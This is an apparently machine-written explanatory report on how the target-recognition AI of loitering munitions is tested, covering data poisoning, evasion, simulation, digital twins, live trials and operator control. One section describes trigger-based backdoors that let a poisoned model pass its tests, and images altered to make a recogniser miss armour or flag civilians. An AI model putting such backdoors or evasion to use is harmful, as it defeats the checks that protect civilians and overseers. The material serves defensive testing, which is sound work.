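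A related method, metamorphic testing, compares a model's answers to two versions of one input. A mirrored picture of a tank still shows a tank, so a different answer indicates a fault even if nobody has labelled the picture.

**Fuzz testing** feeds random and unexpected inputs to the software. Testers might send frames that are completely white, have half their pixels missing or arrive in the wrong order. The recogniser should reject them and report an error. If a frame with missing pixels makes it flag an empty field, or freezes the software for three seconds, the testers have found a fault that ordinary photographs would not reveal. A three-second freeze during a dive would leave the munition no time to respond to a late stop order.

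### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

An enemy can choose inputs far more harmful than random ones. The manual requires testing against data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model) and evasion (giving the finished model inputs designed to cause errors). It also covers attempts to extract information by querying the model.

Poisoning is hard to detect from ordinary test scores. Singh and colleagues cite BadVLA, an attack that makes a robot-control model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, while it still performs its normal tasks well. A poisoned recogniser could likewise pass a test set of 10,000 images if none of them contained the trigger. Testers therefore examine where the training data came from, who could change them and whether any group of images has unusual labels. They can also retrain the model without a suspect source and compare the two versions.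 Digital signatures help to show that nobody altered a file after its owner signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned by then.

In tests for evasion, specialists alter images to make the recogniser miss an armoured vehicle or flag a civilian one. Gallego warned about manipulation of the second kind. Testers with full access to the model can search for its weaknesses more efficiently than an enemy who has only seen it in use, but their results apply only to the kinds of deception they tried. A change that works in an image file may also have no effect when painted on a real vehicle and filmed by a moving camera from 500 m, so testers have to repeat the most worrying cases with real objects.

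### Leaked, mislabelled and synthetic data

A withheld test set can still contain near-copies of the training data. A ten-second video of one tank at 30 frames per second contains 300 nearly identical images. If a random fifth of them go into the test set and the rest into the training data, about 60 test images will have near-copies in the training data. This technically meets the manual's rule because no image appears in both sets, but the score will partly reflect the model's memorization of training images. Shaya warns against random division for the same reason. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping all images from certain locations, recording days and vehicles out of the training data.

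Repeated attempts can also let a substandard model pass by luck. Suppose a recogniser wrongly flags 0.12% of civilian vehicles and the limit is 0.1%. In a test with 10,000 independent civilian images, it would average 12 wrong flags, but about 35% of the time it would make 10 or fewer and pass. If the developer submits five equally poor versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Repeated attempts can leak information too, because the developer can use even a pass or fail result to decide which changes to keep. Testers can limit the number of attempts and use new images for each one. They should also describe failures in general terms, such as "harvesters at dusk", because any picture they hand over is no longer unseen.

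Wrong labels matter more as the limits get stricter. If analysts mistakenly label 20 armoured vehicles as civilian in that set of 10,000, a perfect recogniser will appear to make 20 wrong flags and fail, while a model that has learned the analysts' mistake will do better. Labels can also make a test measure the wrong thing. Liezenga and colleagues found that some detections scored badly because the analysts' boxes included the tank's gun barrel and the models' boxes did not. A tank with a 7 m hull may be 9.5 m long with its gun pointing forward. Seen from the side, a box around the hull alone would overlap the longer box by about 74%. That passes a 50% threshold but fails a 75% one, even though the munition may not need the barrel to find the tank.

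Synthetic images can supply rare cases, and the manual allows them in the independent test set. But if the developer's image generator always shows camouflage nets hung the same way, a recogniser trained on its output may depend on that pattern and score well on any test images from the same generator. The AI guidebook explains that people usually don't know beforehand which patterns a model will rely on, so they can't easily be sure that a generator has reproduced the important ones. It suggests comparing the statistics of real and synthetic data, and the model's performance on each. Testers should also make their synthetic images with different tools from the developer's, and report the results on real images separately.

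### Testing on the weapon's own processor

Developers can compress the model for the munition's small computer by rounding its numbers so that each takes up 8 bits instead of 32. Suppose the recogniser flags anything that scores at least 0.50. Rounding might raise a tractor's score from 0.49 to 0.51, and the munition would then treat the tractor as a target.

Such small changes can decide whether the recogniser passes. If the full model wrongly flags 9 of 10,000 civilian vehicles and the compressed one flags 14, the rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but the recogniser no longer meets its limit of 0.1%. Testers can use differential testing to find every image on which the two versions disagree. This is safer than comparing error totals, which can hide new errors if the compressed model also corrects old ones.

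Processing speed can change too, because a processor may slow down when it gets hot. At 100 km/h, a munition travels about 14 m in half a second, so a result that arrives half a second late is based on sensor data from 14 m further back. Testers therefore need to repeat the independent test on the munition's own processor, at the temperatures it will reach in flight.

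## Simulation and digital twins

An image-recognition system that passes its tests on recorded images still has to work aboard an aircraft that turns, dives and sometimes loses its radio link. Simulation is the first chance to test it as part of the complete munition.

An ordinary simulation usually represents a type of munition. Engineers build it from design data and early measurements, and it stays the same until someone revises it. A digital twin represents one particular munition and is updated with data from that munition. If a storage check shows that the munition's battery has lost 8% of its capacity, the ordinary simulation will still predict a 30-minute flight, but the twin will predict that power runs out in less than 28 minutes.

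Definitions differ on whether data must also flow back to the machine. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), requires only that the model change in real time as new information arrives. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a university study by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center for the Pentagon's operational test office, uses a stricter definition, in which the machine and the model update each other. Under that definition, number 17's twin would also have to send something back to the munition, such as a setting that makes it end its search two and a half minutes early.

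Loitering munitions are hard to model with digital twins because each one spends most of its life in storage and is destroyed in its first attack. Most of the flight data would come from test munitions that land safely, so much of what a programme office might call a twin would be a simulation of the munition type, which engineers correct after each batch of flights. A twin of an individual munition can also go out of date. If a technician replaces the munition's camera and nobody records the change, the twin no longer matches it.

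### From intended use to accreditation

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a nine-step process that starts with a statement of intended use. For the munition, the statement might be "predict how often it detects armoured vehicles on open farmland in daylight, from 300 to 1,000 m away". The team then chooses what to measure, lists the conditions likely to affect it, sets a limit on how far the simulation may differ from live results, and estimates how much data it needs to check that the difference is within that limit. Setting the limit at this stage prevents anyone from widening it later to fit a disappointing result.

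The guidebook advises against using overall mission success to compare simulations with live tests. Detection distance is easier to compare. A simulated mission combines models of the camera, weather, radio and enemy, each with its own errors, and live tests rarely produce enough missions to check the combined result.

Next, engineers build the model. For the camera, they usually place detailed 3D models of vehicles in a virtual landscape and render what the camera would see. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that this lets them control the vehicle's pose, the camera geometry, the background and the lighting. Testers can turn a tank by 10° without changing anything else in the scene, which is almost impossible outdoors.

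Engineers then run the AI in the model. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends using the weapon's actual software where practical, because a simplified copy may behave differently. Engineers can also feed the simulated images to the weapon's real processor to check whether it responds in time. The guidebook also recommends that the government own the simulation, so that the developer's goals do not influence the results. The government may still need the developer's software and technical documents to connect the weapon to the simulation, and has to secure them in the contract.

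As live data arrive, engineers compare them with the simulation's predictions, correct the model and repeat. Early in a programme there may be no live data. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center had no flight data for its model of a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that glides at more than five times the speed of sound, so the researchers checked the model against a published paper and reproduced the paper's results. This was good evidence that they had programmed the equations correctly, but not that a real vehicle would fly as the model predicted.

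Finally, an official decides whether to accredit the simulation for its stated purpose. An accreditation for predicting whether the munition stays inside its box in strong wind does not cover detection rates. In operational testing, a simulation already accredited for another use must go through the process again, although the old records can shorten the work. The American think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans state in advance when and how much testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it.

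### Checking a prediction against live results

Suppose the simulation predicts a 95% detection rate, and the munition then detects the vehicle in 24 of 30 live trials under the same conditions. The live rate is only 80%, but some of the difference could be bad luck. Testers therefore calculate how often a result this poor or worse would occur if the prediction were right. If the trials are independent and *X* is the number of detections, the probability is

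*P*(*X* ≤ 24) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.003,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 24 and C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* detections in 30 trials. A correct simulation would meet a result like this about 0.3% of the time, so this one fails for predicting detection rates. It might still be good enough for predicting whether the munition stays inside the box.

Before changing the simulation, engineers should check that the trials matched the simulated conditions, since a dirty lens could also explain the misses. They should then look for a pattern. If all six misses came from the ten trials in which the vehicle was raising dust, the simulation may be adequate for clear air, where the munition detected the vehicle in all 20 trials. The engineers would need new trials to confirm this pattern, because they noticed it only after seeing the results. They also need new trials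 after correcting the simulation, because a simulated camera can be adjusted until it gives 80% for these 30 cases without being accurate in others.

Sample size affects what such a comparison can show. If the munition had detected 8 vehicles in 10 trials, the live rate would again be 80%, but a result that poor would occur about 9% of the time even if the simulation's prediction of 95% were correct. Many testers would not reject the simulation on that evidence. But with 10,000 measurements of airspeed, a statistical test might detect an average error of 0.3 km/h, which changes the time the munition needs to cross the box by about half a second. The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook therefore tells testers to decide what difference would matter in practice and plan enough trials to detect it.

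Running the simulation more often does not make up for a lack of live data. The standard error of a 95% detection rate is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 simulated attempts and about 0.02 with a million, but the extra runs do not reduce the 15-point shortfall in the live trials. The guidebook distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more of the same data, from knowledge uncertainty, which shrinks only when they learn something new, such as how dust affects the camera.

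Agreement between a simulation and live trials applies only to the conditions tested. For example, the simulated camera might be sharper than the real one and the simulated air hazier. At 500 m, where the testers hold all their trials, the two errors cancel and the detection rates match. At 1,000 m there is twice as much haze in the way, so the errors no longer cancel and the prediction is wrong. More trials at 500 m would not reveal this. Testers can reduce the risk by holding live trials at several distances and by checking parts of the simulation separately, for instance by measuring the real camera's sharpness with a test chart.

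Analysts often use a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation of a simulation, to estimate results for conditions they have not simulated. The metamodel's margin of error measures only how closely it reproduces the simulation, so a narrow margin is not evidence that the simulation matches reality. Statisticians can also combine simulated and live test results into one estimate, but they first need to know how much to trust the simulation.

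### Measured simulation gaps

The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on self-driving cars, notes that this gap can change the result of an individual test. If the munition's simulated radio delivers the stop order 0.2 seconds too early, the munition may pass a test that it would fail in the air. Some simulators also give different results when engineers repeat the same run. This variation is separate from the simulation gap but makes it harder to measure, so engineers should repeat each scenario several times.

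Researchers have measured the gap between simulation and reality mostly on small drones. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a drone that changes shape as it pushes through a 20 cm opening. For the first 0.2 seconds after crossing, the simulation underestimated the drone's median maximum tilt by 42% and its median maximum rotation speed by 15%.

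The researchers attributed the errors mainly to ordinary engineering differences. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, its weight was distributed differently, and its motors responded to commands about 14 milliseconds late. When the researchers entered the real mass and inertia and fitted the motor response to flight logs, the errors fell to 4% for tilt and 6% for rotation speed. They measured this improvement on the same manoeuvre, so it may not carry over to others. The uncorrected simulation had still been good enough to lead them to an effective design, though not to predict tilt. Officials accredit a simulation for a single use because one that is adequate for one purpose may be inadequate for another.

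Simulation errors are smaller in gentler flight. *Crazyflow* (2026) tested a drone simulator by flying the same laps in simulation and reality and comparing the drone's positions. It measured the error as a root-mean-square distance, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. The error was as small as a few centimetres for drones under 40 g, and less than roughly half the distance between opposite motors for drones of 660 g and 2.2 kg. Fitting the model to each drone took only a few minutes of flight data. Public measurements of this kind are hard to find for larger military aircraft, and a munition that dives at a moving target flies very differently from a drone on a set course.

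*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, also notes that simulators often model motors as responding instantly, whereas real motors take about 0.15 seconds, their time constant, to make roughly 63% of a commanded change. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on aerodynamics and underestimated the losses at the connections between software and hardware. A simulation of the munition could therefore model its flight and camera perfectly but omit the delay between them.

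*FlightDiffusion* (2025) had a drone perform nine manoeuvres, including landing and flying through a tunnel, 20 times each in simulation and in reality. Average success rates did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.758), and the researchers called the two statistically equivalent. That claim is too strong, because finding no significant difference between nine pairs of success rates does not prove that there is none. Success rates are also a coarse measure, since a drone can get through the tunnel every time and still tilt much further than its simulation predicted.

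The gap between simulated and real camera images probably matters more for the munition's first claim than the gap between simulated and real flight. According to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones, because the objects, backgrounds, sensors and arrangement of the scene all differ. In a simulated weapon test, the recogniser has usually been trained on real photographs and has to interpret rendered images. It may do worse than it would in the field, or better if the rendered scenes are cleaner than real ones.

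Heat-sensing cameras are especially difficult to simulate. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) explains that rendering software handles the spread of heat, the range of brightness and noise differently from real sensors. Engineers can measure some of the difference with the Earth Mover's Distance, which calculates how much brightness they would have to shift to turn one image's distribution into another's. But a rendered tank could have the right amount of heat in the wrong places, so they also compare textures, edges and the features that a neural network extracts. They can check more directly by photographing real vehicles, rendering the same scenes and counting how often the munition's recogniser gives different answers.

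Higher resolution alone would not fix the shortcomings of synthetic images. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026), researchers trained detectors to find mines from the air. They made one set of artificial images by shrinking real images to the low resolution of their synthetic ones and restyling them. When the training data included no ordinary real images, detectors trained on this set scored 9.8 or 18.2 points higher, depending on the detector, than those trained on an alternative synthetic set. The real content evidently helped, even at low resolution. The value of synthetic images also varied with conditions such as altitude and season, so one good result would not justify using them across a whole operating envelope.

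### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Testers can avoid some of these errors by using real equipment for the parts they cannot simulate well. Live, virtual and constructive testing combines three kinds of component:

| Component | People | Equipment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Real | Real | A munition without a warhead flies over a range |
| Virtual | Real | Simulated | A soldier at a simulated control station sends the stop order |
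| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | Software moves a column of enemy vehicles |

All of these could be part of one test. The real munition flies over an empty field while a computer adds simulated tanks to its camera feed, and the soldier calls off the attack from a base 500 km away. The test includes real wind, real vibration and a real person's reaction time, without putting a tank crew in danger. It does little to show whether the camera would recognise a real tank, because the tanks in the feed are simulated.

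The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive parts and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. According to GAO, the US Army's test command has run an event that mixed live and virtual equipment at sites across the country.

Connecting the parts creates new errors. If the computer adds a simulated tank moving at 40 km/h to the picture 0.3 seconds late, the tank appears more than 3 m from where it should be. The munition might then miss because of the network. Simulation platforms also handle rotation differently, so engineers have to translate each movement correctly between them. Before blaming the weapon for a failure, testers should replay the recorded data and check the timing.

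### Randomised conditions and the search for failures

When every part is simulated, testers can run far more missions than any range could host. Ten thousand missions of 30 minutes would take 5,000 hours of flying, but 50 computers running at ten times real speed could simulate them in 10 hours. The autonomy guidebook warns that some AI software works properly only in real time. At that speed, the same 50 computers would need about four days.

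When people write scenarios, they tend to choose conditions they have already thought of. Automatic domain randomisation, a machine-learning technique, uses software to vary the conditions instead. For the munition, it might change the light, weather, terrain, camera noise and motor strength from one mission to the next. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports that when small drones estimated positions and orientations in unfamiliar surroundings, training on randomised backgrounds reduced one measure of error by nearly 40%. Testers use the same kind of variety to find failures. They should use different software from the developer's, as with synthetic test images.

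Experts have to choose realistic ranges, and the mix of conditions affects the result. Suppose the munition fails in 4% of missions in fog and 0.1% of other missions. If half the simulated missions have fog, it fails in about 2% of them. If only 5% of real missions would have fog, the expected failure rate is about 0.3%. Simulating more fog than soldiers will encounter can help testers find faults, but they must correct for the extra fog before using the result as a forecast.

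Random missions are also inefficient for finding very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 missions has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 runs. For a failure that occurs once in a million, the chance is only 1%.

Automated search can find some of these failures by concentrating on conditions where the results look unusual or change quickly. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes two methods:

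- **Outlier search** looks for missions that differ greatly from the rest. If the munition normally needs 111 m to turn back from the edge, with a standard deviation of 5 m, a turn of 140 m is nearly six standard deviations out and deserves an explanation.
- **Boundary search** looks for places where performance changes suddenly. The munition might obey 99% of stop orders at jamming level 6 and only 40% at level 7. The software would then concentrate its runs between those levels.

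A simple boundary search halves the interval at each step. On a scale from 0 to 10, it can locate a single drop in performance to within 0.01 in about 10 steps, while an evenly spaced search would need to test 1,000 levels. Each step still takes many runs because chance affects the outcome, and engineers need more complicated methods when several conditions change at once. The results help testers choose which conditions to test in their few live flights.

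Another approach is to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. The NASA slides *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* describe a tool that uses reinforcement learning to do this. The program controls the disturbances in the simulation and learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible. Suppose one enormous position error, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, would carry the munition out of the box. Three moderate gusts, each with a 1 in 10 chance, might do the same when combined with a smaller position error that has a 1 in 20 chance. If these events are independent, the second sequence has a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring. It is five times as likely as the first, so engineers should probably fix it first.

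These methods depend on a representative simulation. A program that searches for failures may report thousands that result from a single error in the simulated physics. Engineers therefore have to examine the reported failures and, where they safely can, reproduce some of them with real equipment. However long the search runs, it will miss any failure that the simulation cannot produce.

### Simulated enemies

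Simulation is weakest where the outcome depends on an enemy. Programmers might have the simulated enemy only jam radios, hang nets over its tanks and drive into woods. A real enemy might instead bolt sheet metal to civilian buses so that the munition classifies them as armoured vehicles. If the simulation contains no such buses, even 100,000 simulated missions will not reveal this error, and the test report may still look excellent.

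Reinforcement learning does not remove this limit. A learning program that controls the enemy could discover that jamming works best in the last four seconds of a dive, but it can only combine the actions that programmers gave it. Real people in a virtual simulation can improvise more, within the limits of the simulator's controls. The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook says that simulations of future threats include "substantial supposition" by experts. Where live data are impossible to collect, it accepts a largely qualitative evaluation if the experts use rigorous methods and record their reasons.

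CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of the enemy. Each programme would then not have to build its own, and results would be easier to compare. But a wrong assumption in a shared enemy model would affect every weapon tested with it, so a separate team should supply some of the scenarios.

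Simulation still offers large gains in scale and safety. It is the only practical way to test thousands of stop orders in the last seconds of a dive. The physics of turning in a crosswind is also understood well enough that a validated model can provide strong evidence about whether the system will stay inside the box. In simulations of enemy deception, a failure is more informative than a success because it gives engineers something definite to investigate. A success covers only the tricks in the program, and enemies will keep inventing new ones.

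### Digital twins in US testing policy

GAO's December 2025 audit examined whether American testing policy includes these tools. The auditors compared the policies of the Pentagon and the military services with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins and collecting user feedback throughout. These companies also use digital threads, shared sources of up-to-date information that connect everyone working on a product.

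Pentagon policy included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases but largely left them out for the two procurement routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO also reviewed the plans of eight weapon programmes, including the F-35 and F-22 fighters, and none considered using digital twins to support repeated cycles of testing. GAO picked the eight as illustrations, so they do not represent every programme.

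Part of the problem is access to contractors' models and data. Air Force testers told GAO that they depend on procurement officials to obtain these, which has sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Officials from nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for input when writing their procurement strategies, which is when testers could have asked for a digital twin.

GAO made 13 recommendations, four to the Secretary of Defense and three each to the Air Force, Army and Navy. It recommended that testers have a say in procurement strategies, including on access to digital twins, and that test plans be built around repeated cycles of testing supported by the twins. It also recommended agreements on how users will give feedback during testing.

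The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which concerned user agreements. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, although the Air Force argued that its existing policy already met some of them. The Pentagon's testing offices replied that they could not require testers' input into procurement strategies until the department changed its procurement policy. The Navy saw value in digital twins but also wanted to wait for that change.

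The audit is good evidence that policy makes little provision for digital twins, but it does not measure how accurately twins predict how weapons behave. GAO was mainly concerned with speed and used commercial companies as its example. A company can update its twins with data from products that customers use every day, whereas a munition may be stored for years, and few commercial products have an enemy trying to make them fail. A rule that requires a twin would therefore also need to require its validation.

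In March 2026 all 13 recommendations were still open, according to GAO. The Pentagon and the Air Force planned to revise their testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. Several of the other changes depend on new procurement policies, which the Pentagon expected to finish by January 2028. Meanwhile, a programme office that wants its testers to have the developer's model has to require it in the contract.

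## Live trials on ranges and with operational units

In live trials, testers use the real munition to check the simulation's predictions and to find faults that nobody thought to simulate. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook explains that a simulation can cover a huge number of conditions only because it simplifies them, while a trial with real equipment is accurate but too slow and expensive to repeat in many conditions. The guidebook therefore recommends concentrating live trials where the outcome is uncertain. If the simulated munition finds a tank in the open under a high sun in 999 of 1,000 runs, but a tank under a net in low sun in only 550, most of the live flights should test the second case. A few should still test the first, in case the simulation is wrong.

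### From the bench to live fire

A campaign for the munition might have six stages:

| Stage | What testers vary | What they record | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware on the bench | Temperature, battery voltage, radio strength | Delay between the stop order and the movement of the fins | Whether the electronics are ready to fly |
| Surrogate aircraft | Vehicles on the ground, light, height | Video and the recogniser's answers | Whether the recogniser works on live video |
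| Restricted range | Wind, jamming, timing of the stop order | True position and the munition's own estimate | How far to reduce the safety margins |
| Developmental trials | Targets, concealment, decoys | Detections, wrong flags, internal scores | Whether the munition meets its requirements |
| Operational trials | Missions, crews, enemy tactics | Mission results and operators' actions | Whether ordinary soldiers can use it effectively |
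| Live fire | Type of target, angle of impact | Damage and spread of fragments | Whether the warhead works and the safety distance is right |

In bench tests, engineers connect the real camera, processor, radio and fins to a real-time simulation of the flight, mainly to check timing. If the radio takes 0.2 seconds to pass on a stop order, the processor 0.3 and the fins 0.1, the munition travels about 17 m before it starts to turn away.

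Before the first flight, the team should also look for ways the trial itself could go wrong. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, the team goes through the commands in a system and works out when each could be dangerous, for example if it came too late or not at all. A stop order that makes the munition climb straight ahead could carry it out of the box if the munition is near the edge when the order arrives. The guidebook describes a case in which experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For example, some procedures for handing over control between the software and a human were ambiguous. The method depends heavily on the skill of the people using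 it, and it does not directly show how likely each problem is.

A surrogate is a stand-in aircraft that carries the weapon's software and sometimes its sensors. The guidebook suggests starting with something as simple as a foam model aeroplane, then moving to a small military drone and, for fighter software, a modified jet. This makes early crashes cheap, but the surrogate may behave differently from the weapon. A surrogate flying at 50 km/h keeps each vehicle in view for twice as long as a munition flying at 100 km/h, so the recogniser gets twice as many frames of each vehicle. Testers could correct for this by discarding every second frame.

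On a restricted range, testers fly the munition itself, without a warhead and far from the public. The range needs its own radar or cameras to track it, because a munition with a false position fix could leave its permitted area while its log still shows it inside. Flights begin in the middle of the range and move closer to the edge as the results allow. CNAS recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a failure in one endangers people differently than a failure in a crewed aircraft does. Adapting the rules could speed up trials, but ground crews and support boats still work close to these machines.

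The flight data should also go back to the simulation engineers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few weapon programmes reported testing a complete physical prototype connected to a digital twin or digital thread in an operational environment.

In developmental trials, the test team controls what the munition encounters and records data from inside the software, a practice the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. If the munition fails to respond to a tank, the log may show that the image was blurred, that the recogniser scored the tank at 0.48 when the threshold was 0.50, or that the recogniser flagged the tank but the flight software then lost track of it. Each fault needs a different repair. However, the log may not explain why the learned model gave the tank a score of 0.48.

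In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the munition in an exercise alongside other units, while a separate team plays the enemy and chooses its own tactics. It helps to compare the munition's choices with those of soldiers who pick targets from the same video. Officials will view a munition that chooses correctly in 90% of cases differently depending on whether the soldiers managed 70% or 99%.

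In live fire, testers shoot real warheads at empty vehicles. They take few shots because each one destroys a munition. The Pentagon uses "live fire testing" more narrowly, for tests of how much damage a weapon does and how well a system survives being hit. News reports use the term for any shot with a live weapon, which can happen well before operational trials.

### Choosing which combinations to fly

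US rules require military testers to use scientific and statistical methods to plan their trials. An important one is the designed experiment, in which testers vary several conditions together in a planned pattern. Suppose they want to know how low sun, camouflage nets and inflatable decoy tanks affect the munition's choice of target. Two settings for each condition give eight combinations, and the testers fly ten passes over a real tank in each. The results here are invented:

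| Run | Sun | Net | Decoys | Correct choices in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | No | 10 |
| 2 | Low | No | No | 9 |
| 3 | High | Yes | No | 9 |
| 4 | Low | Yes | No | 4 |
| 5 | High | No | Yes | 9 |
| 6 | Low | No | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | High | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| 8 | Low | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A tester who changed one condition at a time would fly only runs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Each change alone reduces the number of correct choices by one in ten, so the tester might expect about seven with all three together. The actual result is three, because low sun and a net do much more harm together than separately. The full design also uses every pass in every comparison. To judge the effect of decoys, testers can compare the 40 passes without them (80% correct) with the 40 that had them (70% correct), though a difference this small could be chance.

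The number of combinations of test conditions soon exceeds what a programme can test. Four positions of the sun, three kinds of concealment and three numbers of decoys give 36 combinations. Five types of vehicle raise this to 180, and four levels of jamming to 720. Flying ten passes for each combination would take 7,200 passes, or 600 days on the range at 12 passes a day. A programme that has booked 30 days can fly 360 passes.

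Testers can save flights by flying only a balanced part of the full design, but they lose information. In the example, runs 1, 4, 6 and 7 include each setting of each condition twice. In those four runs, the munition is correct in 70% of passes without decoys and 80% with them, so decoys appear to help, the reverse of the full result. The harmful combination of low sun and a net occurs only in run 4, which has no decoys, so testers cannot separate the effect of that combination from the effect of decoys.

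The guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which testers use the results of each round to plan the next. If they were surprised that decoys helped, they could fly the other four runs.

The order of the passes matters too. If testers fly all the passes with nets on the second day, after dust has settled on the camera, they cannot tell the effect of the nets from the effect of the dust. Randomizing the order reduces this problem, but testers cannot randomize it fully because they cannot choose when the sun is low and a crew may need an hour to put up a net.

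### Whether operators understand, trust and can stop the weapon

The guidebook divides an operator's awareness of a situation into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. To measure this, testers could pause a simulated mission at random moments, blank the screen and ask the operator where the munition is, which vehicle it is following and what it will do if the radio link drops. An operator who gets only the third question wrong can read the display but does not understand how the weapon behaves.

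Trust is harder to measure. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, researchers fitted the cockpits of L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical reactions, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. The readings gave only clues to whether pilots trusted the AI to fly while they dealt with the wider battle, since a hard turn can also raise a pilot's heart rate.

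Testers can also watch what operators do. Suppose they stage 100 simulated dives, 90 at permitted targets and 10 at civilian vehicles. One operator stops two of the wrong dives and none of the correct ones, which suggests too much trust in the system. Another stops all ten wrong dives but also 50 correct ones, which suggests too little. This test may still overstate how well operators would do in the field. They see a wrong dive about every ten attempts and stay alert, whereas soldiers who have watched 200 correct dives in a row may stop paying attention.

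Testers time the whole process to check whether operators can stop the munition. In an 18-second dive, the 3-second limit on stop orders leaves 15 seconds to notice the error, decide and send the order. If 20 operators take 11 seconds on average but four of them take more than 15, one in five would be too late even though the average is within the limit. The guidebook recommends tests that account for stress, workload and fatigue, so testers should repeat the exercise late at night and with one operator supervising several munitions.

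Problems like these are expensive to fix late. CNAS recommends that operators work with developers from early in a programme and help choose the performance measures, because a system that scores well on technical measures may still perform poorly in the field.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that can imitate other aircraft and take commands from experimental software. Machine-learning controllers flew it in mock dogfights as part of the Air Combat Evolution programme. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the flights took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, with new programming almost every day. Engineers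 could swap one programme's software for another's in minutes, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, then let the AI attack, and finally had the two aircraft approach nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet (about 600 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The software had limits meant to prevent collisions, and safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The AI broke none of the training rules.

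Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that officials would not say how often the AI beat the human pilot. The programme manager said the flights were meant to show that the team could test such software safely in air combat. They are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that any one controller is reliable, because the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. The head of the Test Pilot School also said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned controllers for flight-critical systems.

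The aircraft has since been used to test a safety monitor that overrides dangerous commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in which the monitor completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against its limits. A human pilot flew the aircraft in those tests, so they did not show how the monitor performs with a learned controller.

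### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, meant to accompany its crewed fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew on 31 October 2025, 556 days after development began, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). It was carrying inert missiles by February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

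The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes three stages of testing. Flights with inert missiles showed how the aircraft handled with the extra load. The team then checked in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. In July, the aircraft fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a digital target. According to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the aircraft's software received the target's track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The shot therefore tested the steps from the operator's order to the launch. It provided little evidence about whether the aircraft could identify a target, and the missile had no physical target to hit.

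The competing YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) states that nobody was hurt but the aircraft was a total loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that flights stopped for six weeks while the manufacturer and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Similar errors had spoiled the simulation of the shape-changing drone. A test programme that concentrated on target recognition could easily miss such a fault.

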